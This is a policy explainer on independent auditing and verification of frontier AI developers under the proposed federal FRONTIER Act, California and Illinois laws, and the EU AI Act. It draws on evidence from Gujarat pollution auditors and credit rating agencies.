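### What happens between a report and a reply

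Once hired, an IVO would monitor the developer continuously. The developer would have to give it prompt access to staff, systems and uncensored records, and the IVO would have to say in its report if the developer withheld anything important. Its assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version before officials see it. A senior person at the IVO signs the report and certifies that it leaves out nothing important. If the IVO learns that a previous conclusion no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report.

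| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Within another 7 days | Within another 7 days |
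| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of getting the report | Within 21 days of getting the report |

For example, an IVO might report on 1 March that a model's safeguards against biological misuse fail if a user rephrases a question enough times, and recommend a second filter. The developer would have until 15 March to say whether it will install one. If it says it will instead train the model to refuse more often, the IVO would have until 22 March to say whether that is enough. By 31 March, the Under Secretary would have the developer's plan and the IVO's opinion of it, and the developer would have to publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

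If the IVO judges the plan inadequate, the bill provides no direct way to make the developer do more. A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary, but not if it answers on time and honestly says it will ignore the recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, and it is unclear whether rules made under it could bind developers.

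Fathom supports the bill, but its priority for improving it is to give the government more ways to push companies to close known gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. Until then, most of the pressure on companies would come from publicity. A company might fix a fault because it does not want customers or investors to read that its safeguards are inadequate, or because it fears that a lawyer will quote the report after an accident. This pressure would be weaker if the developer could remove the most worrying details from the public version, but the Under Secretary can see the uncensored report and review whether the developer removed too much.

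### How an IVO loses its licence

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after certain findings. These include a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods.

Under the most unusual rule, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It keeps the licence only if it can show that it had identified the fault in a report, that it had recommended corrections that would have been adequate, and that the safeguards failed because the developer did not make those corrections.

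In the example of the biological safeguards, suppose the developer refuses to install a second filter that the IVO recommended, and testers later get dangerous instructions from the model. The IVO keeps its licence if the filter would have worked. If the developer installs the filter exactly as recommended and the testers still succeed, the IVO loses its licence because its remedy was inadequate. It also loses its licence if it never noticed the weakness, however carefully it looked.

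The Under Secretary can order a further assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, so a second examiner could expose a careless IVO before anyone is hurt. This is the bill's best answer to the problem of rare catastrophes. But the second examiner would have to know more or test differently, since two IVOs that used the same methods would probably miss the same faults.

The rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, because staying silent is the riskiest thing it can do. That should offset some of the temptation to please a client, but it could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can imagine. If a report made 200 recommendations, the developer and officials would have trouble seeing which five mattered.

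Revocation might also be too severe for officials to use. If three IVOs served all the very large developers, revoking one's licence would leave some of the most important companies without an assessor, perhaps for months. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence once she makes the finding, but she can avoid making it. A fine or a temporary suspension would be easier to impose, but the bill provides for neither as a penalty for poor work by an IVO. It also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits, so it relies mainly on the threat of revocation to deter poor work.

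### No approval before release

A developer does not need its IVO's approval to release a model. It has to publish a report describing the risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new model, but it writes this report itself. If the IVO reported in March and the developer finished a new model in May, the developer could release it in May, and the IVO's next regular report might not arrive until September.

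Before then, if the new model made one of the IVO's earlier conclusions wrong, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of realising this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model. In either case, the public might already be using the model or have downloaded its weights.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal does not give its outside evaluator a veto. Anthropic's would let governments block dangerous models, but it does not give a private examiner a veto either.

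The revocation rule is a good reason not to give an IVO a veto. An IVO that missed a fault could lose its business, while one that raised a false alarm would lose at most a client. If it could also stop releases, it would have the same reason as a cautious drug official to hold back models that were probably safe, but it would not answer to voters or have to give the developer a hearing. Because an IVO can only recommend, its excess caution causes the developer some engineering work and embarrassment rather than months of lost sales. The drawback is that its warnings may have no effect unless the government acts on them.

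### When the government can step in

An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that there is one. The bill defines "imminent" only as present or impending, so the IVO would have to judge how close a danger has to be. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. He can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO.

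The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement. He must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow that. The order lasts at most 45 days, and he cannot issue another one on the same facts. To extend the restriction, he must replace the provisional order with a final order, supported by written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with new findings.

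Either kind of order has to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and name any correction that would remove the danger. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and gets a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show enough evidence for the order. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and someone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

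These rules deal with most of the complaints about the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026. A company in Anthropic's position would know what to fix and when the order had to end. But except for constitutional challenges, the bill lets judges review a provisional order only after a final order has followed it. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI each lasted less than three weeks, so under these rules both could have ended without a judge looking at the evidence.

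According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The text applies this limit to the President too. But the limit covers only restrictions made for that reason, so an official who instead cited the need to keep sensitive technology from foreigners might still be able to use export controls. The limit would also do little about polite requests like the one to OpenAI, because a company that chose to cooperate would have no reason to sue.

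### State laws and the November revision

The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and reporting safety incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, enforce their general laws and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could also sign up to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

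Under the July bill, a state with stricter auditing rules would have to give them up in return for the federal system. Supporters of preemption say that one national standard is cheaper than many state ones. In November 2025, an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, most of which do not concern frontier models, so it is of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act.

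ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included protections for employees who speak up. Under the July bill, an employee could confidentially report a serious safety incident, as any member of the public could, but not a company's quiet failure to follow its own framework. An IVO might never learn of such a failure unless someone inside the company felt safe enough to report it.

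On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep laws that offer more protection. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues reported that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. By 29 November, she had not released the full text, so the details of any changes to the IVO system were still unknown.

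Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and according to Politico, Trahan might go ahead without him. When he introduced the bill in July, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors promised in their summary that uniform standards would replace a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A federal minimum would not do this, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. The revision removes much of what made the original bill worth supporting for a Republican who wanted fewer state rules.

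The July bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills that have not become law expire at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes in the remaining weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress opens in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats, enough to pass Trahan's version without Republican help. In the Senate they will have 56, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to reach a final vote. Trahan could therefore do without Obernolte, but she would still need several Republican senators, who may also object to letting stricter state laws stand.

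## What do the laws passed so far require?

While Congress debated the FRONTIER Act, two states passed laws on auditing AI developers. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to be audited every year. California will control who may work as an AI auditor, but it does not require developers to hire one. In the European Union, developers arrange their own tests, and the European Commission can also examine models directly.

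### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Both laws use the term "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, this could be a check that it followed the safety framework it published under SB 53, California's 2025 law. It is a compliance audit, so the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework itself is good.

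From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers, sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Applicants list the laws they audit under and any certifications they hold, and supply a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. The summary mentions no examination or minimum qualification, so registration seems closer to a listing than a licence.

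The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's biological testing until March 2029 could not audit that testing before March 2030.

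The auditor's report must describe any limitations of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and include remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms that an auditor broke the rules, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, which makes it easier for accounting firms to qualify, although experience with company accounts does not teach them how to test a model for hacking ability.

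### The voluntary tier

SB 813 lets the agency designate some auditors as IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that has demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the measurements for that assessment. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest.

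An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The IVO must not depend on the developer for its operations or management.

The agency will also write the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The FRONTIER Act is harsher, because an IVO would lose its licence if it failed to notice inadequate safeguards in a model. In California, an IVO that followed accepted methods and missed a fault could probably keep its designation. California's approach is fairer to the IVO, but gives it less reason to look for dangers that the accepted methods do not cover.

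Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes to its funding, governance or application. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

The agency will have to resolve an apparent inconsistency in the enacted text. An IVO is by definition an AI auditor, and an AI auditor is by definition someone who carries out compliance audits, but under another clause an IVO need not carry out compliance audits to register. That clause is probably meant to admit organisations that only test models for dangerous capabilities, although the definition seems to exclude them.

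An earlier version would have given IVOs an official standard to apply. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standard, a minimum one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for whether a model's risk was appropriate, given its purpose and the severity and likelihood of harm. The committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would apply the advanced standard.

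The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two standards. Instead, the agency considers existing standards and best practices when it writes its criteria, and consults working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. SB 813 therefore largely leaves each IVO to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide.

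### No duty to hire an auditor

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. AB 1405 does not require this either, according to a summary on Mondaq. A developer could therefore ignore both laws, and no registered auditor or IVO would have a right to enter its offices.

California had already considered compulsory audits. SB 53 would originally have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. In the debate over AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that audits were costly and the auditing industry was still developing, according to the committee's analysis of an earlier version of that bill.

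Without a legal duty, developers need another reason to pay for an audit. A customer or insurer might ask for one, or a developer might hope that an audit would help it in court. The first AI version of SB 813 relied heavily on developers' hope of legal protection.

### The offer of protection in court

In 2025 legislators replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a plan for private certification of AI. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements.

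In return, developers would have received protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Legislators weakened this protection and then removed it. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues the developer. The table shows how certification, or later an audit, would have affected the case.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | What it would mean for the patient |
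|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Affirmative defence: the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the model had a valid certificate when the injury happened | Proof that the developer was careless might not be enough to win |
| Amended version | Rebuttable presumption: the court would assume that the developer took reasonable care | The patient would have to produce evidence to overturn the assumption |
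| Enacted law | An audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive | The patient argues the case in the ordinary way, and the audit is part of the evidence |

The argument for the original offer was that developers need a reward for joining a voluntary scheme. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI models, so a developer cannot easily know what counts as reasonable care. A certificate would have given it an answer in advance. In exchange, the certifier could have demanded more testing than the law required.

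The offer was contested because it would have disadvantaged injured people, who had no say in it. The developer would have chosen the certifier, and a lenient certifier could have sold the same legal protection as a strict one. A developer with a valid certificate would also have had less reason to fix a problem found after release. The changed presumption would still have disadvantaged injured people, though less, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how careful it was.

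The protection would have weakened lawsuits over smaller harms, where they work best. Damages deter catastrophes poorly, but a large developer can afford to compensate one patient, or a thousand, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful.

The audit provision that remains in the enacted law is modest. Mondaq's summary calls the meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could cite the audit to show that it took safety seriously, and the patient's lawyer could then point out that the auditor had warned about the fault that caused the harm. An audit could therefore weaken the defence of a developer that ignored its findings.

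Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make anyone liable. Unlike the proposed FRONTIER Act, the law does not protect IVOs from lawsuits, so a careless IVO could be sued under ordinary state law.

### Newsom's order and the November report

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must also finish key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

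The order asked state officials and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November. They had to consider whether frontier developers should have IVOs on site, and whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They also had to study an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch". In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

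The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the regulatory markets proposal. Their advice went into a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends compulsory oversight. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article citing the Anadolu news agency, says that licensed IVOs would turn mandatory state standards into tests, continuously assess the major developers and give regulators their uncensored findings. Hadfield and Clark proposed a similar division of labour.

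According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), verification would apply during training, development and deployment. An independent verification organization (IVO) could therefore examine a model before anyone outside the company used it. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

The report seems less definite about embedded evaluators. The list of recommendations in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* does not include stationing evaluators in the laboratories. According to UA.News, IVOs would have "sufficient access" to models, and evaluators can get some kinds of access remotely. An evaluator on site can also talk to engineers and notice when a team skips a test.

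CalMatters reports that California could revoke the licences of auditors that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days.

The shutdown power is the part most likely to be challenged in court. California officials could order a developer to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, most developers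 would have to wait for a final order before a court reviewed a provisional one.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The statement CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory audits, which would be a regular cost for developers even in years when nothing went wrong.

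### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires some developers to have audits. According to the law firm Cooley, the requirement covers companies with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets those conditions.

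These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, explain how the company will respond, and cover internal use as well as deployment. The company must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The yearly auditor checks four things:

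- whether the developer substantially complied with the Act;
- how well its internal controls and governance work;
- whether it departed from the Act's requirements in any important way;
- what it should improve, where recommendations are appropriate.

This is mainly a compliance audit. The auditor could recommend a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, but a company that kept its old one would still comply with the law if it had set that threshold properly and responded as promised.

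The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the report. Outsiders can use the published documents to compare companies if the redactions leave enough detail.

The Act places few limits on who may do this work. Auditors need appropriate expertise, must avoid specified conflicts of interest, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Illinois does not license them or keep a register of them. Auditors of frontier AI also do not yet have a set of agreed standards like the one accountants developed over decades for financial audits. In the first years, each developer will therefore have a lot of influence over the design of its audit, because it chooses the auditor and negotiates the contract.

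### Auditors without audits, and audits without licensed auditors

California and Illinois each have only part of an auditing system. California is preparing to decide which auditors are trustworthy, but those auditors may have no clients. Illinois ensures that auditors will have some clients, but it lets each developer decide which auditors to trust.

AB 1405 appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law, since applicants must list the California laws they audit under. An auditor who checks a San Francisco developer's compliance only with Illinois law might therefore not need to register in California. If the auditor also checked compliance with SB 53, they would have to register from 2029.

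A developer could voluntarily combine the two states' systems by hiring a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit. Illinois could also amend its law to require this, so that it wouldn't need its own licensing office. If California adopts the November recommendations, it will have both an audit requirement and designated auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override Illinois's audit rule if Congress passed it.

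Until then, the Illinois law will probably affect developers more. Even a mediocre auditor has to examine a company's controls and sign the findings, whereas an IVO, however good it is, can't find problems if nobody hires it. But developers and the public could get used to weak audits, which would make strict ones harder to introduce later.

### Europe tests the model

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. A small income does not exempt a provider from these duties.

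Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate those models using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers may use their own testers, outside testers or both.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside testing if a model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the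 EU's AI Act.

An outside evaluator under the code tests what the model can do, while an auditor in Illinois mainly checks what the company did. Neither needs a licence. A developer could pass an Illinois audit even if European evaluators found its model dangerous, or fail because of a missing document even if its model was safe.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the provider complied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. For these evaluations, the Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

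If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses access or disobeys can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

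These powers let the Commission check a developer's chosen evaluators, which Illinois has no way to do. But a provider can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval. Vietnam goes further for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment, according to Cooley.

### Duties, dates and penalties

| Law | Who has the duty? | Main duty | When? | What happens after a breach? |
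|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Since 1 January 2026 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Register and stay independent | Registry due by 1 December 2027; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
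| California SB 813 | Auditors that choose to become IVOs | Meet the state's criteria and report every year | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Suspension or loss of designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Have an independent compliance audit every year | From 1 January 2028 | Enforcement by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

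## Would auditors paid by developers report what they find?

From 2028, a developer covered by the Illinois law will choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire it the following year. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose their IVOs in much the same way. An auditor that reports a serious fault could therefore lose the client to a less thorough or less frank competitor.

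People who test AI models already feel this pressure, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she said they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she gave no example of an evaluator leaving out a finding. But it suggests that a developer can withhold access as well as fees. An evaluator that can no longer see unreleased models also loses the experience that makes its work worth buying.

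### Freedman and Scholl

The newsletter Transformer published two opposing views of the problem in 2026. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wrote *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* after the Supreme Court ruled that a president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will. He concludes that no agency can stay out of politics, so the government should separate measuring a model's dangers from deciding what to do about them. CAISI and competing private IVOs would measure the dangers. Elected politicians and officials would still decide how safe a model must be, and when to fine a company or halt a model.

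Freedman expects competition to keep the measurements good. The IVOs best at finding risks and affordable ways to reduce them would keep getting work, and any that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. He admits that companies could abuse the competition and that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. He writes that we already know how to work on such risks, but doesn't explain how.

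Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replied in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that an IVO would do best by applying the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible, because its clients would pay for that. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would remove this incentive, but in his view it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. He also did not think anyone could insulate facts from politics, pointing out that people still fight over vaccines even though they are safe.

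Some of Scholl's criticism does not apply to the FRONTIER Act. He describes a voluntary scheme like the first AI version of SB 813, whereas the federal bill would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. But his main objection still applies, because those developers would choose which IVO to hire.

Freedman and Scholl disagree mostly about whom an IVO has to please. Freedman focuses on the government because it grants the accreditation, while Scholl focuses on the developer because it pays the fee. An IVO would have to please both, and its behaviour would depend on which could hurt it more.

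### What an honest report could cost

Suppose an auditor discovers a serious fault and wonders whether to leave it out of the report. Four numbers matter:

- F is the value of the client to the auditor, meaning all the profit it expects from future work;
- q is the chance that an honest report loses the client;
- p is the chance that somebody exposes a false pass;
- L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

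Staying silent pays when

q × F > p × L

Suppose a client is worth $20 million to an auditor, and an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If a false pass has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $100 million, the false pass costs $5 million on average. The auditor is therefore $5 million better off, on average, keeping quiet. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI auditors, so the example shows only how they interact.

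The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to remove the temptation.

| Quantity | In the example | Temptation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure, p | 5% | Above 10% |
| Loss if exposed, L | $100 million | Above $200 million |
| Chance that honesty loses the client, q | 50% | Below 25% |
| Value of the client, F | $20 million | Below $10 million |

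Smaller changes to q and p can also be enough when combined. If q fell to 35 percent and p rose to 7.5 percent, an honest report would cost the auditor $7 million and a false pass would cost $7.5 million.

The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when honesty is against their interests. It also leaves out two things that weaken the incentive to report. Exposure may take years, and at an interest rate of 7 percent, a loss of $100 million ten years from now is equivalent to about $51 million today. The partner who looks after a client may also have different incentives from the firm, because he may owe his whole career to that client and may have retired by the time anyone finds the fault.

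### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, it has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factories chose their auditors and paid them directly.

The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly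 $480 at the time) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

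- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

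The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also measured the pollution at some of these plants, without warning the plants' auditors.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all the pollutants as legal. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

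Under the new rules, this share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not simply attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to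 distinguish from chance.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits made plants cleaner where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when inspectors found it slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

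The researchers tentatively put the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and its benefits at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still write the same false report.

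The study lasted only two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have started colluding with them. Even so, the old system is a warning for legislators. It certified auditors, rotated them and threatened to take away their certificates. But officials considered the reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors had little reason to fear exposure.

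### Rating agencies before 2008

Gujarat's auditors were small firms, little known outside the state. A famous firm has more reputation to lose, and Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can give auditors better incentives even when their clients hire them. But they add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without supervision.

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and similar investments by how likely they are to repay. In the years before 2008, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an agency's analyst thought a security did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a competing agency, as Scholl describes. The government had certified these agencies, much as it would license IVOs. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA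 in 2006 later lost that rating.

Some of these failures were honest mistakes about house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest business interests mattered too. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that the staff who monitored complex securities at one agency judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded staff who set the ratings given to investors. The gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake, as the model would predict for a larger F.

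The penalties came late and were small enough to survive. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states, and it is still in business. Scholl argues that an agency that refused to give issuers the ratings they wanted would have lost its share of a booming market immediately, while the punishment for giving them was about a decade away.

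Reformers tried to weaken the link between the fee and the rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required banks to pay upfront, so they could no longer pay only for the ratings they liked. Two years later the Senate voted for Al Franken's plan to have a board assign agencies to certain securities. The final law called for a study first, and the plan never took effect. Issuers still choose and pay most of their raters.

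The same law, the Dodd-Frank Act, made it easier to sue rating agencies. In a 2015 article, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that the agencies afterwards gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The threat of lawsuits seems to have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate.

### Company auditors after Enron

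Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, compare IVOs with the accountants who audit public companies. They write that a company does not decide whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit, and that verification could become a similar sign of credibility for AI developers. However, companies do choose the accountants who audit them.

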